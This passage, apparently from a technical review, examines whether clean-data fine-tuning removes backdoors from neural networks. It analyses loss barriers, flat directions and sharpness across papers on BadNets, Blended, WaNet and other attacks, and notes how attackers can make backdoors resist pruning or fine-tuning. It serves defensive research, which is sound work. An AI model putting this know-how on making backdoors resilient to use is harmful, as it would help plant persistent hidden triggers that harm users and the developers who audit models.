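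This theorem doesn't prove the conjecture that a missing connection implies different mechanisms, although Lubana and colleagues present it as support. It proves a limited form of the converse, that different mechanisms imply a missing connection. It follows that if two of these networks are connected, they use either the same feature or different features of equal complexity. Lubana and colleagues argue that the second case hardly arises in practice, because gradient descent would learn all equally simple features together. That argument, like part of the proof, relies on earlier findings about which solutions gradient descent tends to reach.

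A check of the result used networks with 512 hidden neurons and 50,000 artificial examples. A network trained on data with both a simple and a complex feature used only the simple one. It could be connected to another network that used the simple feature, but not to one that used the complex feature, even after reordering the neurons.

They conclude that fine-tuning on clean data works well only if the desired mechanism is about as complex as the shortcut. Otherwise the network has to cross a barrier.

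### Text classifiers that fall into clusters

In a separate test on language, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared copies of BERT, a pre-trained language model, fine-tuned on three tasks. For each task, the copies differed only in their random seeds. There were 100 models for MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, 100 for QQP, where it decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and 48 for CoLA, where it decides whether a sentence is grammatical.

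Each task also had a diagnostic test that exposes shortcuts. For MNLI, the test contained pairs such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat". The words overlap, but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, so a model that relies on shared words gets the pair wrong.

Juneja and colleagues grouped models by the largest barrier on any stretch of the line connecting each pair. Models in the same group were linearly connected, but barriers separated them from models in other groups. The researchers also tried realigning the neurons, but found no reordering that reduced the barriers.

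| Task | Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | Ordinary | 0.844 | 0.839 |
| MNLI (accuracy) | Diagnostic | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| QQP (F1 score) | Ordinary | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP (F1 score) | Diagnostic | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA (correlation) | Ordinary | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA (correlation) | Diagnostic | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The result is clearest on MNLI, where the clusters were almost equally accurate on ordinary data but the 12 models in the smaller one relied much more on shared words. The other two tasks provide weaker evidence. On CoLA, the smaller cluster was a single model. On QQP, cluster membership matched ordinary performance better than it matched the diagnostic score, and Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the diagnostic test may not capture the real difference between the clusters.

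These results are also an exception to the pattern that Neyshabur and colleagues found in image classifiers, because the models ended up in different basins despite being fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. The basins were also hard to leave. On QQP, models near the boundary of the smaller cluster sometimes drifted towards the larger one, but those near its centre became more firmly part of it as training continued.

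The evidence for the second claim is mixed. Loss barriers tended to separate models with different strategies, as the conjecture predicts, and connected models tended to behave alike. But connected models could still differ considerably. Within the larger MNLI cluster, diagnostic accuracy averaged 30%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Behavior also varied along the line between two models that relied on shared words. Diagnostic loss was clearly lower in the middle than at either end, although there was no barrier on ordinary data. Juneja and colleagues also connected the clusters with a curve along which ordinary loss stayed nearly constant but diagnostic loss rose to a peak.

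The clusters may be specific to BERT. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but had longer pre-training, showed no clear clusters. The LessWrong post cites this as a case where fine-tuned models are connected, but Juneja and colleagues report barriers between the RoBERTa models similar in size to BERT's.

*Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) finds that linearly connected networks have more in common than low loss. Blending their weights gives a network whose features in each layer point in nearly the same direction as the corresponding blend of the two networks' features. This held across several architectures and datasets, but it doesn't require the two networks to have the same features.

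### Cues and triggers

Applying these results to backdoors assumes that a trigger works like a cue. Both are simple patterns that override the rest of the input. But unlike a trigger, a cue also helps the network classify many ordinary inputs during the first round of training. When the cue is removed, a network that depended on it makes many errors, so its clean loss is high and fine-tuning has to change the weights. A backdoored network already classifies clean inputs well, so its clean loss is low before fine-tuning begins.

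The two-weight model shows what follows from this. Let x₁ carry the real information and let x₂ be 0 unless the cue or trigger is present. With squared error, the gradient for the second weight is

∂L/∂w₂ = average of 2(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − y)·x₂,

which is zero on clean data because x₂ is always 0. A network that relied entirely on the cue starts at (0, 1). Fine-tuning on clean data moves w₁ from 0 to 1 and leaves w₂ where it was, so the network learns the real task and keeps the shortcut. A backdoored network might start at (1, 5). Its clean loss is already zero, so neither weight moves. It could lose the backdoor by lowering w₂ to 0, and the clean loss would stay at zero the whole way. No barrier is involved. The backdoor survives because it lies along a flat direction.

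In a real network, the same weights produce both responses, so changing one response can disturb the other. This disturbance is large in the cue experiments because the network has a lot to relearn. A backdoored network has little to relearn, so the cue results probably overstate how much plain fine-tuning would disturb a backdoor.

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) and *BAN* (2024) both say that standard fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor because clean data doesn't activate it. *Fine-Pruning* adds that the gradients of the backdoor neurons are therefore close to zero, so fine-tuning hardly affects them. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) suggests, as one possible reason, that the backdoored model already fits the clean samples well, so fine-tuning makes only minor changes.

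The limited converse from the one-hidden-layer proof doesn't cover backdoors, because it compares networks that use different features to classify the same data. A backdoored network and a repaired one can use identical features on clean data. For example, the proof's own network could have a neuron that is inactive on every clean input and active only when the trigger is present. Shrinking that neuron's weights steadily to zero removes the backdoor and leaves every clean output unchanged, so the original and repaired networks are linearly connected on clean data even though only the original responds to the trigger. For backdoors, then, a connection on clean data doesn't imply a shared mechanism, even in the setting where the theorem holds.

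The analogy also fails on inputs that carry the pattern. A cue agrees with the picture, so a network that uses the cue and one that uses the picture can both have low loss on images with cues, and it makes sense to ask whether a barrier separates them. But because a trigger contradicts the picture, only a network with the backdoor has low loss on the attacker's labels.

The learning-rate result may not carry over to backdoors. A large learning rate removed the cue, but the rate only multiplies the gradient. In the two-weight model, clean data gives the backdoor weight w₂ a gradient of exactly zero, so changing the rate has no effect on it. Weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls all weights towards zero, would eventually shrink w₂, but it would also act on w₁. In a real network, a large rate might still damage a backdoor through shared weights, but only as a side effect of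 training on clean data.

A barrier might still exist in real backdoored networks. *Fine-Pruning* gives an explanation close to the basin account. It treats fine-tuning as ordinary training from a starting point that the attacker chose, and notes that the backdoor can survive if a nearby minimum of the clean loss still contains it. According to *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, a 2024 survey, the sharpness-aware study found that weight norms barely changed after fine-tuning, and proposed that fine-tuning can't escape its local minimum. But weights also barely change when their gradients are close to zero, so the finding fits both explanations. Measuring the clean loss between the backdoored checkpoint and a backdoor-free network would help to distinguish them.

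## What lies between a backdoored network and its fine-tuned copy

Two research groups have tested backdoored image classifiers along straight lines in weight space. Wei and colleagues conclude that plain fine-tuning stays trapped near the checkpoint, in a region where the backdoor still works. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, conclude that a backdoored model and a repaired one are in separate loss basins. These conclusions appear to conflict, but the two groups connected different kinds of models, and the barrier that Min and colleagues report is in the error on triggered inputs, which plain fine-tuning does not optimize. Neither group found much of a barrier on clean inputs.

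### Past the fine-tuned model

Wei and colleagues used PreAct-ResNet18, a standard image classifier, for the test in which most backdoors survived fine-tuning on all the available clean data. They then measured the clean loss and the backdoor loss along the line

θ(t) = θ_init + t(θ_ft − θ_init), for t between 0 and 2.

The backdoored checkpoint is at t = 0 and the fine-tuned copy is at t = 1. The line continues in the same direction to t = 2, twice as far from the checkpoint as the fine-tuned copy. The four attacks were BadNets, which adds a patch to the image; WaNet, which warps the image slightly; and Input-aware and SSBA, which generate a different trigger for each image.

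Between t = 0 and t = 1, the clean loss fell steadily. The backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except BadNets. Beyond t = 1, the backdoor loss rose substantially and the attack success rate dropped, while the clean loss changed little.

The basin account's first claim mostly lacked direct evidence. This result supplies it, because the line runs from a checkpoint to its own fine-tuned copy. The clean loss falls the whole way, so no rise in loss separates the two networks. B_avg would still give a positive barrier here, equal to half the total fall.

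Beyond t = 1, in the direction fine-tuning had already moved the model, there were weights with a weaker backdoor and about the same clean loss. No barrier in the clean loss separated them from the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning probably stopped where it did because going further would barely have lowered the clean loss. Wei and colleagues similarly write that plain fine-tuning "lacks the directional pressure" to leave.

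They also call the model "trapped", which suggests a wall, but their definition of the "backdoor region" doesn't include one:

G_bd = {θ within distance r of θ_init for which L_bd(θ) ≤ c}.

The backdoor region is the set of weights near the backdoored checkpoint at which the backdoor still works, meaning that the backdoor loss is at most a threshold c. Plain fine-tuning does not include this loss in its objective, so a rise in the loss does not stop fine-tuning from moving the model out of the region.

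Another result in the same paper is hard to reconcile with these curves. In their main comparison of defences, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the same architecture on clean data amounting to only 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The table gives the results in percent, ordered by clean accuracy before fine-tuning.

| Attack | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
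|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 93.5 | 92.8 | 99.9 | 96.1 |
| LF | 93.2 | 92.4 | 99.3 | 78.4 |
| SSBA | 92.9 | 92.1 | 97.9 | 74.8 |
| BadNets | 91.3 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 1.5 |
| WaNet | 91.3 | 93.5 | 89.7 | 17.1 |
| Input-aware | 90.7 | 93.1 | 98.3 | 1.7 |
| SIG | 84.5 | 90.8 | 98.3 | 2.4 |

Here, fine-tuning largely removed the WaNet and Input-aware backdoors, although both survived in the interpolation experiment, where clean data was supposedly ample. The two experiments may have used different learning rates or training lengths. Whether these two backdoors survive seems to depend on the details of fine-tuning.

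The three backdoors in the table that survived were also in the models with the highest clean accuracy. The WaNet, Input-aware and SIG models had more to relearn, and they gained between 2 and 6 points of clean accuracy as they lost their backdoors. BadNets is an exception, since its model lost both clean accuracy and the backdoor. Seven attacks are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern fits the flat-direction explanation, since we would expect it if fine-tuning disturbs a backdoor mainly while correcting other errors.

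### The Taylor argument and its assumptions

Wei and colleagues explain the rise in backdoor loss with a second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope and curvature there. Let d = θ_ft − θ_init, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the backdoor loss at θ_init. They assume that θ_init is a local minimum of the backdoor loss. The slope there is then zero and the curvature isn't negative in any direction, so

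L_bd(θ(t)) − L_bd(θ_init) ≈ (t²/2)·dᵀHd ≥ 0.

If dᵀHd is positive, doubling the distance from the checkpoint quadruples the rise in backdoor loss.

The assumption isn't guaranteed, because the attacker minimized a mixture of two losses. If a share α of the training data is poisoned, a minimum of the mixture requires only that

α∇L_bd + (1−α)∇L_clean = 0.

The two gradients can cancel without either being zero. With α = 10%, the backdoor gradient would then be nine times as long as the clean gradient and point the opposite way, so a small step down the clean loss would raise the backdoor loss nine times as fast as it lowered the clean loss. Wei and colleagues saw no such rise before t = 1 for three of the four attacks. Their measurements, rather than the way the attacker trained the model, make a backdoor gradient near zero plausible for those checkpoints.

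Quadratic growth is also too slow to explain a curve that is flat up to t = 1 and then climbs steeply. If the backdoor loss has risen by 0.01 at t = 1, the formula gives a rise of 0.04 at t = 2, which would leave the backdoor working. The steep part of the curve must come from terms the expansion leaves out.

More importantly, the formula doesn't include the clean loss, and d could be any direction. The argument gives a reason why moving away from the checkpoint should weaken a backdoor, but not why plain fine-tuning stops before that happens. Wei and colleagues called the argument a "theoretical justification" in an earlier version of the paper. In the published version, they offer it only as "conceptual understanding" and acknowledge its limitations.

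### A step in the error on triggered inputs

Min and colleagues drew their lines to purified models, which are models treated with backdoor repair methods. One of these methods prunes neurons, one reconstructs the trigger from the model, and several modify fine-tuning, though the study did not test plain fine-tuning. For comparison, they included "exact purification", in which a defender who knows the trigger fine-tunes on triggered images with their correct labels.

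That accounts for much of the apparent conflict. Wei and colleagues' lines ended at models in which most of the backdoors still worked. Min and colleagues used stronger methods, so it isn't surprising that their lines ended elsewhere, at models in which the attack success rate was close to zero. For example, when 5% of the training data was poisoned, exact purification of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 lowered the average success rate across four attacks from 99.1% to 1.3%.

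Min and colleagues infer that the backdoored and purified models are in different loss basins because the backdoor error rises between them. They call this rise an error barrier. The backdoor error is one minus the attack success rate on test images with the trigger. It is close to 0 at the backdoored checkpoint and close to 1 at the purified model, so it has to rise somewhere along the line between them. With exact purification, the error stayed high along most of the line and fell only within the fifth nearest the checkpoint. With the other methods, the attack success rate had already recovered to more than 20% in the half nearest the checkpoint.

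Whether this is a barrier depends on the formula. In the invented curves below, the error goes from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 1 and never exceeds 1.

| Shape of the rise | Height above the worse end | B_avg | B_line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even slope | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sudden step at t = 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Sudden step at t = 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Min and colleagues use Frankle and colleagues' convention, B_avg, which gives 0.5 for all three curves. For exact purification, the endpoint errors of 0.9% and 98.7% alone guarantee a barrier of at least 49 percentage points, far above the 2 points that Frankle and colleagues allow for noise. But an error that changed steadily from one endpoint to the other would give the same result, so by this measure a working backdoor and a successful repair always have a barrier between them.

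For exact purification, B_line is roughly 78 points, since the error was still about 98% at t = 0.2, where the straight interpolation is only about 20%. This value reflects where on the line the backdoor stops working, which matters to an attacker who wants to restore the backdoor by retraining the purified model. It doesn't mean that a hill separates two low points, since only the checkpoint has low error.

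Min and colleagues also connected the exactly purified model to the other purified models. The backdoor error stayed high along the connecting lines, so they placed all the purified models in one basin. This stretches the usual meaning of "basin", because a basin normally has low loss throughout, and here the error on triggered inputs is uniformly high.

None of these curves describes the clean loss, so a steep increase in backdoor error is no obstacle to plain fine-tuning.

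### A flat direction and a wall with two weights

An invented example with two weights shows how a flat direction differs from a barrier. The weight u controls the ordinary task, which the network does perfectly when u = 1. The weight v controls the backdoor, which works when v = 1 and is gone when v = 0. Fine-tuning starts from a backdoored checkpoint with v = 1.

In the flat case, the clean loss depends only on u:

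L_flat = (u−1)².

In the walled case, it has an extra term:

L_wall = (u−1)² + 4v²(1−v)².

The extra term is zero at v = 1 and v = 0, so both cases have a backdoored solution and a backdoor-free one, each with zero clean loss. Halfway between them, at v = 0.5, the extra term reaches 0.25. The barrier height is therefore 0.25 under both B_avg and B_line, because both ends have zero loss.

Plain fine-tuning moves u to 1 and leaves v at 1 in both cases. In the flat case, the slope along v is zero everywhere. In the walled case, the slope is 8v(1−v)(1−2v), which is zero at v = 1 because the checkpoint is at the bottom of a dip.

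Weight decay affects the two cases differently. Suppose the learning rate and the decay coefficient are both 0.1, so each step subtracts 0.1 times the slope and 0.01 times the weight itself from each weight. In the flat case, nothing opposes the decay, so v shrinks by 1% per step. After 200 steps it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, and the backdoor is mostly gone. In the walled case, v falls only to about 0.99, where the slope of the wall balances the decay.

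The decay would have to be more than ten times as strong to pull v over the wall. Decay that strong would also hold u below 2/3, which would raise the loss on the ordinary task above 0.11. At the original strength, u settles at about 0.95 and that loss is 0.002.

The cases also differ if something has already weakened the backdoor. If v starts at 0.6, plain fine-tuning leaves it there in the flat case. In the walled case, v is still on the backdoored side of the peak, so fine-tuning moves it back to 1. Training on clean data would in that case restore a weakened backdoor without any triggered examples.

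| | Flat case | Walled case |
|---|---|---|
| Highest clean loss between v = 1 and v = 0, with u = 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| v after plain fine-tuning from v = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v after 200 steps with weight decay | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| v after plain fine-tuning from v = 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

In a real network, the backdoor is spread over many weights, and weight decay is a less reliable test. Many image classifiers rescale each layer's output to a standard size, so shrinking all of a layer's weights together doesn't change the rescaled output. The test from the last row of the table is easier to apply to real networks. A researcher could blend a backdoored model with a repaired one, fine-tune the blend on clean data, and see whether the attack success rate rises again.

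### The clean loss along the way

Measuring the clean loss along the straight line between the weights of the backdoored checkpoint and those of a network that has lost the backdoor would distinguish the two cases in a real network. The loss stays level if the direction is flat, and rises and then falls if there is a barrier. The second network also needs a low clean loss, and it should be trained from the checkpoint so that a difference in neuron order doesn't produce a barrier unrelated to the backdoor.

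If the loss stays level along the straight line between the two networks, that proves a route without a barrier exists. A hump rules out only the straight route, since a curved path might go around it. The two-weight example doesn't show this difference because its wall has the same height at every value of u, so no path can go around it.

Min and colleagues come close to making this measurement in an appendix, where they repeat their interpolation with clean test images, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training data poisoned. They report "almost no clean error barrier" for a range of purification methods, so the models they place in separate basins appear to share one on clean data.

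| Line from the backdoored checkpoint | On clean inputs | On triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| To the plainly fine-tuned copy (Wei and colleagues) | Loss falls steadily | Backdoor loss stays low, except for BadNets |
| Up to twice as far in the same direction (Wei and colleagues) | Loss changes little | Backdoor loss rises substantially |
| To a purified model (Min and colleagues) | Almost no barrier in error | Error rises from near 0 to near 1 |

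This looks much more like the flat case than the walled one. A defender could move from the backdoored model to the purified one without passing through a region of poor clean accuracy. Plain fine-tuning doesn't take that route because the gradient from clean data doesn't point along it. Clean loss may even rise slightly along the route, which would weakly favor staying at the backdoored model. The backdoored models in this setting averaged 94.6% clean accuracy, and the exactly purified ones averaged 93.5%.

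The evidence has gaps. Min and colleagues measured error, which can stay level while the loss rises. If a network's confidence in the right answer falls from 99% to 51%, its prediction doesn't change, but the usual cross-entropy loss goes from 0.01 to 0.67. Wei and colleagues did plot the clean loss, but their line didn't end at a network known to be free of the backdoor. A few triggered examples were enough to bring the backdoor back in most of the purified models, so those models still carried traces of it. Exact purification was the main exception among the existing methods. The most convincing test would be to measure the clean loss on the line from the backdoored network to an exactly purified model, preferably for several architectures and attacks.

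The pruning experiments in *Fine-Pruning* provide older evidence of a flat route. Pruning removes neurons one at a time from the last convolutional layer, starting with those least active on clean inputs. The first removals affect neither clean accuracy nor the backdoor. Later ones disable the backdoor while clean accuracy stays close to its original level, and clean accuracy falls only after that.

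Pruning each network until its clean accuracy had dropped by about 4% reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for a face recognition backdoor, from 77% to 13% for a speech backdoor and from 98% to 35% for a traffic sign backdoor. Removing a neuron that is inactive on clean inputs moves the network's weights in a direction along which the clean loss is flat.

*Fine-Pruning* describes how an attacker can prevent this by making clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons, so that pruning the backdoor also damages the ordinary task. Other flat directions might remain, but the defender can no longer find one by looking for inactive neurons. The evidence for flat directions may therefore be weaker against attackers who anticipate the defence.

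### A theorem that rules out both obstacles

Under some conditions, plain fine-tuning is certain to work. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, prove that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor if the losses are strongly convex. Strong convexity means that a loss curves upward by at least some fixed amount σ > 0 in every direction. Formally, for any two sets of weights x and y,

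(∇L(x) − ∇L(y))·(x − y) ≥ σ‖x − y‖².

In their setting, the attacker's model θ_mix minimizes a mixture of the backdoor loss and the clean loss, with a share α of poisoned data. The clean model θ* minimizes the clean loss alone. Li and colleagues first limit how far the attack can have moved the model:

‖θ_mix − θ*‖ ≤ α‖∇L_bd(θ*)‖ / (ασ_bd + (1−α)σ_clean).

They then show that SGD on the original clean data, with a learning rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at step t, brings the model within a distance ε of θ* after

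αγ / [ε(ασ_bd + (1−α)σ_clean)]

steps. Here γ limits how quickly the gradient of the backdoor loss can change. If both losses have the same σ, the expression simplifies to αγ/(εσ). Doubling the share of poisoned data then doubles the number of steps, and so does halving the permitted distance.

Strong convexity rules out both the flat case and the walled case. In the two-weight example, let x be the backdoored solution (u, v) = (1, 1) and y the backdoor-free solution (1, 0). The gradient of the clean loss is zero at both points whether or not there is a wall, so the left side of the inequality is 0. The right side is σ, because the points are a distance of 1 apart. Since σ is positive, the inequality fails in both cases.

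A strongly convex loss has only one minimizer. If the backdoored checkpoint and a backdoor-free network both minimized the clean loss, they would be the same network. So the theorem covers only backdoors that reduce the model's clean performance, in a landscape where the clean gradient always leads back to the clean solution. The SIG model in Wei and colleagues' comparison resembles this situation, since its clean accuracy started at 84.5% and fine-tuning raised that accuracy while removing the backdoor. The Blended model does not resemble it, since its clean accuracy was 93.5% and its backdoor survived fine-tuning.

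Li and colleagues also experimented with deep networks, whose losses aren't strongly convex. They planted backdoors in a ResNet-9 and then updated it up to 15 times, with five epochs of fine-tuning each time. With each update, the handwritten digits of MNIST rotated by a further 4 degrees, and the CIFAR-10 photographs shifted slightly in hue. The backdoors faded over successive updates, as the theorem would suggest. But the changing images gave the network something new to learn each time, and larger changes made the backdoors fade faster. The updates also included weight decay. The fading therefore doesn't show that clean data from the original distribution would have been enough.

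The theorem predicts that a backdoor will last longer when a larger share of the data is poisoned. This held at low shares, but beyond a certain point, backdoors survived fewer updates as the share grew, and eventually none. Li and colleagues suggest that deep networks forget features in a more complicated way than the theory describes.

Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 removed the backdoors within one update, but lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 15 updates from 92% to 60%. A schedule that increased the rate to 0.5 and then reduced it to zero within each update usually removed the backdoor in one update and kept accuracy at 91%. Large steps might have carried the model across a loss barrier or disturbed weights that the backdoor shares with the ordinary task. A higher learning rate also strengthens weight decay, which shrinks the weights in proportion to the rate. The experiment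 doesn't separate these possible causes.

Longer training helped much less. Raising the number of epochs per update from 5 to 20 shortened the backdoors' survival in most cases, but only slightly. Li and colleagues suggest the weights might be trapped in a local minimum. A flat direction in the loss would explain the result equally well.

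## How the sharpness of the minimum affects escape

A high learning rate removed the backdoors in Li and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that the backdoored checkpoint was in a minimum too narrow for large steps. Sharpness is the curvature of the loss at a minimum. The usual measure is λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), which gives the curvature in the direction where the loss rises fastest.

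### When a gradient step overshoots

Suppose the loss near a minimum at w = 0 is L(w) = ½λw². Its slope is λw, so a step with learning rate η moves the weight to

w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w.

The weight ends up closer to the minimum if ηλ is below 2, but if ηλ is above 2, it lands further away on the other side, and the next step takes it further still. The table shows the weight after each step for η = 0.01.

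| Step | Wide minimum (λ = 20) | Narrow minimum (λ = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.080 | −0.400 |
| 2 | 0.064 | 1.600 |
| 3 | 0.051 | −6.400 |

A real loss resembles a parabola only near its minimum. Further out, the weights may move to another region or keep bouncing between the two sides of the minimum. So if ηλ > 2, the model can't settle in the minimum, but this condition isn't enough to predict where it will go.

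Escape also depends on the direction of the curvature. In the walled version of the earlier two-weight example, the curvature along the backdoor weight v is 8 at the checkpoint, so v can't settle there at a learning rate above 0.25. In the flat version, no learning rate moves v, and a rate above 1 only drives the task weight u away from its solution.

### Eigenvalues before and after fine-tuning

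In *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023), Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues argue that backdoored models end up in sharper minima than clean ones because they have to learn two kinds of data. They measured the curvature of the loss on clean data, over all the weights, for PreAct-ResNet18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. λ_max was 20.1 for a clean model and between 564 and 716 for models with four different backdoors. At a learning rate of 0.01, ηλ would be 0.2 for the clean model and at least 5.6 for the backdoored ones, so plain gradient descent shouldn't be able to settle at the backdoored checkpoints.

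They then fine-tuned for 100 epochs at that rate, using a set of clean images about 1% the size of the training set. They tuned the whole network, only the classifier (the last layer) or only the backbone (the layers before it). The table shows the results for BadNets and Blended, which mixes a second image into the whole picture.

| Weights tuned | BadNets: λ_max | BadNets: attack success (%) | Blended: λ_max | Blended: attack success (%) |
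|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 573.8 | 100 | 715.5 | 100 |
| Whole network, SGD | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Backbone, SGD | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Classifier, SGD | 556.1 | 98.3 | 541.7 | 97.3 |
| Classifier, natural gradient | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

SGD removed both the backdoor and the sharpness when it could change the backbone, but both remained when it could change only the classifier. This fits the step-size condition if the sharp directions lie mainly in the backbone. Updates to the classifier depend only on the curvature among its own weights, which can be much lower than λ_max for the whole network.

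Tuning the classifier with SGD for 2,500 epochs reduced the Blended attack's success rate to 7.1%, but reduced BadNets' only to 82.3%. Such a slow decline looks more like the effect of a small gradient than of a loss barrier, although random variation between batches could eventually carry a model over a low barrier.

Natural-gradient fine-tuning changes the update to

θ ← θ − ηF⁻¹∇L.

F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ggᵀ over the clean examples, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label. F measures how much a change in the weights affects the model's predictions. Multiplying by its inverse shortens steps in sensitive directions and lengthens them in insensitive ones. The method also includes a penalty that keeps weights important to clean data near their starting values.

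Karim and colleagues say the natural gradient is more likely to escape poor minima. But the Fisher matrix F approximates the Hessian, so in the one-dimensional example the curvature cancels out and each step moves the weight to (1 − η)w. At η = 0.01, the step never overshoots the minimum, however narrow it is. The method more plausibly works by amplifying the small gradients that clean data produces along nearly flat directions.

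It is also unclear whether the fall in sharpness removes the backdoor or only accompanies its removal. The repaired models' eigenvalues were well below the clean model's 20.1, so fine-tuning did more than undo the attack's effect on curvature. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) finds in ordinary fine-tuning experiments that curvature falls as a model becomes more confident. In a simple two-class model, the curvature is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Raising p from 90% to 99% cuts the curvature by a factor of about nine without changing any predictions.

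A follow-up paper, *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024), tested a direct penalty on sharpness. Across eight attacks, its method reduced the attack success rate to between 2.7% and 6.4% without the penalty and to between 0.1% and 2.6% with it, so most of the removal didn't depend on the penalty. For the four attacks measured in the 2023 paper, the follow-up reports the same eigenvalues and attack success rates for its new method as the earlier paper did for natural-gradient tuning, so it can't count as an independent replication.

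### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Sharpness-aware fine-tuning looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has low clean loss. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues apply it in four steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of the clean loss on a batch of clean images.
2. Use g to estimate the change ε in the weights that would raise the loss most, within a budget ρ.
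3. Compute the gradient again at w + ε.
4. Return to w and take an ordinary step using the second gradient.

The change in step 2 is

ε = ρT²g / ‖Tg‖,

where T is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. Larger weights therefore get larger changes. In one dimension, with a budget that doesn't depend on the size of the weight, the second gradient for positive w is λ(w + ρ) instead of λw. The extra push λρ is strong in a narrow minimum and weak in a wide one.

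They tested it against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training data available as clean samples. The first three rows show the attacks against which plain fine-tuning was least effective.

| Attack success (%) | Before | Plain fine-tuning | Sharpness-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LF | 99.1 | 93.9 | 3.8 |
| SSBA | 97.1 | 90.0 | 2.8 |
| Blended | 97.7 | 82.2 | 4.9 |
| Average of all ten | 95.7 | 38.8 | 2.5 |

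Average clean accuracy was about 92% after either kind of fine-tuning. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the sharpness-aware method left an average attack success rate of 1.2%, compared with 41.8% for plain fine-tuning, but its clean accuracy was 3.6 points lower.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to weight size. Neurons that responded strongly to the trigger tended to have large weights, and sharpness-aware fine-tuning shrank those weights more than others. They don't report Hessian eigenvalues, so their experiments don't show that the repaired models reached a flatter minimum. The second gradient was much larger than the ordinary one, so bigger updates may explain part of the effect.

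This method would fail in the flat two-weight example, because the clean loss has no slope along v even at the perturbed weights. Its success suggests that backdoor directions in real networks aren't completely flat. For example, perturbing earlier layers might make a dormant backdoor neuron respond to clean images, which would give the clean loss a slope along that neuron's weights.

The two groups report very different results for plain fine-tuning. With 1% clean data, the Blended attack's success rate after fine-tuning was 88.0% in Zhu and colleagues' experiments and 4.8% in Karim and colleagues'. Both used the same architecture and dataset, a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 epochs. However, clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points in the first case and 6.5 in the second, so the second procedure disturbed the network much more. The procedures could differ in the number of updates per epoch, for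 example. The checkpoints could also have differed in sharpness, which only Karim and colleagues report.

### Backdoors in flatter regions

Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) provide more evidence in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*. They measured loss and attack success along straight lines in weight space from backdoored ResNet-18 models to their fine-tuned copies. For an ordinary BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, the clean loss stayed level along the line, while the backdoor loss rose gradually and the attack success rate fell almost to zero.

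This is close to the measurement missing from the earlier experiments, and it is evidence that a flat route exists, at least for BadNets. But a low attack success rate doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone, as Min and colleagues found with their purified models.

Advanced methods, including sharpness-aware fine-tuning, also moved most of the ordinary backdoored models out of the region where the backdoor worked. Plain fine-tuning was sensitive to the learning rate. On GTSRB, doubling the rate from 0.005 to 0.01 reduced the attack success rate of the BadNets backdoor from 93% to 3%. A threshold like ηλ = 2 could produce such a drop, but Pham and colleagues didn't measure the curvature.

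Backdoors placed in flatter regions resisted both plain and advanced fine-tuning. The backdoor loss stayed low along the whole line to the fine-tuned model, while clean accuracy improved slightly. Gradients were also smaller early in fine-tuning, so these models had less reason to move. To explain why movement did little harm to the backdoor, Pham and colleagues use the approximate bound

L(θ_ft) − L(θ_init) ≤ ½λ_max‖θ_ft − θ_init‖².

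For a move of length 2, the loss could rise by at most 0.02 if λ_max were 0.01, but by up to 2 if it were 1. They assume that λ_max is close to zero in the flatter regions. Flatness can't be the whole explanation, since plain fine-tuning still removed most of the backdoor from models trained only to be flatter. For models that match images with text, *BadCLIP++* (2026) derives a similar link between the curvature of the backdoor loss and forgetting.

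### Sharpness of which loss?

Karim and colleagues' 2023 eigenvalues describe the clean loss. Pham and colleagues' bound uses the loss on a mixture of clean and triggered examples. If a share a of that mixture is triggered, the Hessians are related by

H_mix = (1−a)H_clean + aH_bd.

Suppose neither the clean loss nor the backdoor loss curves downward in any direction at the minimum of their mixture. If 10% of the examples are triggered, the largest Hessian eigenvalue of the clean loss is at most about 1.1 times that of the mixture, and the largest for the backdoor loss is at most 10 times that of the mixture. A very flat minimum of the mixture is therefore also flat for each loss separately.

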